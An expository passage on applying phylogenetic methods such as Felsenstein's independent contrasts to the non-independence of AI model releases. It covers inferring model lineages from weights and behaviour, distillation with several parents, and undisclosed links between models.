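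Linguists also compare related cases, often using a multilevel model with an effect for each language family. *Computational Typology* (2025) explains that this captures only part of the dependence because it ignores the structure within families. Spanish, for example, is much closer to Portuguese than to Hindi, although all three are Indo-European. A single effect for each AI developer would likewise treat two versions of one model as no more alike than two unrelated projects at the same company.

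In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein published a method that uses the whole family tree. He imagined 40 species that fall into two groups of 20 close relatives. If two traits were graphed for all 40 species, they could appear strongly related because of a single split between two ancestors.

The method replaces species with differences between relatives. Suppose that species A1 and A2 separated one million years ago, as did B1 and B2, and that the ancestors of the two pairs had separated three million years before that. Some trait has the values 2 and 4 in the A species, and 8 and 10 in the B species. If traits drift at random, the variance of a difference is proportional to the time over which it built up. Each difference is therefore divided by the square root of that time:

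- A2 and A1 differ by 2 after one million years on each side, which gives 2/√2 = 1.4.
- B2 and B1 also give 1.4.
- The pairs have averages of 3 and 9. Each ancestor had three million years of separate history, and the method adds half a million on each side because an average is only an estimate of the ancestor. This gives 6/√7 = 2.3.

The four related species become three independent numbers. Accounting for time makes the large gap between the pairs less remarkable.

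The same tree gives a correlation for every pair of species. A1 and A2 share three million of their four million years of history, so their correlation is 0.75, while an A species and a B species have a correlation of zero. For estimating an average, the four species provide as much information as about 2.3 independent ones. A tree of AI models could in principle give a correlation for each pair of releases, replacing the single guessed ρ.

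Felsenstein's method needs the correct tree, the length of its branches and a reasonable account of how traits change. Random drift describes AI poorly, because developers deliberately push capability upwards. A common upward trend would cancel out of the differences between living species, which have all had the same time to change, but not out of the differences between models released in different years.

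### Whether AI models have a family tree

Developers often publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, and others train new models from them. *Spanner* (2026) used weights to measure the distance between models, and tested the method on 87 models from the Qwen series whose ancestry is known. A standard measure of how well distances fit a tree runs from 0 for a perfect fit towards 1 for a poor one. It averaged 0.03 within a lineage but 0.27 across lineages, so a tree describes close relatives much better than the whole population.

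Most new crossings come from models whose companies keep the weights private, but researchers can still compare what these models write. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a tree from models' behaviour, without using release dates, and the tree broadly matched the known history, such as the progression from Llama 2 to Llama 3. However, *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM, an earlier method based on outputs, produces an unrooted tree with the known models only at its tips. Such a tree can't show which model descends from which.

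Behavioural similarity is also more useful for finding a model's close relatives than for sorting models into families. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a model's nearest neighbour belonged to the same documented family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. But when the same study cut its tree into 19 groups, the groups barely matched the families.

Undisclosed relationships between models make the problem worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Counting them as separate releases from separate companies would probably mean counting nearly the same model twice.

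Distillation can also give one model several parents, which a branching tree can't represent. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a model whose training data included answers from both OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. Traces of distillation can also persist in later models, and the study detected them in all twelve models descended from two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. Linguists have a similar difficulty when languages borrow from their neighbours, and *Looking forward* (2025) reports that they have only recently begun to model history that doesn't branch like a tree.

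Unrelated models can also resemble each other, perhaps because they learn from much the same text. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether distillation explained why small language models organise certain information in similar ways. Two models trained from scratch showed the shared pattern more strongly than two distilled Llama models did. A complete family tree of models would therefore still miss some of the dependence.

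The analysis is possible even when the tree is uncertain. Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, infer many possible language trees from vocabulary, and *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021) repeats its correlation test on 1,000 likely trees for one group of languages. Analysts of AI could similarly repeat their analysis with a few plausible groupings, by release, model family, developer and period, and report how much the estimated speed or acceleration changes. A result that holds only when every release is treated as independent would deserve little confidence.
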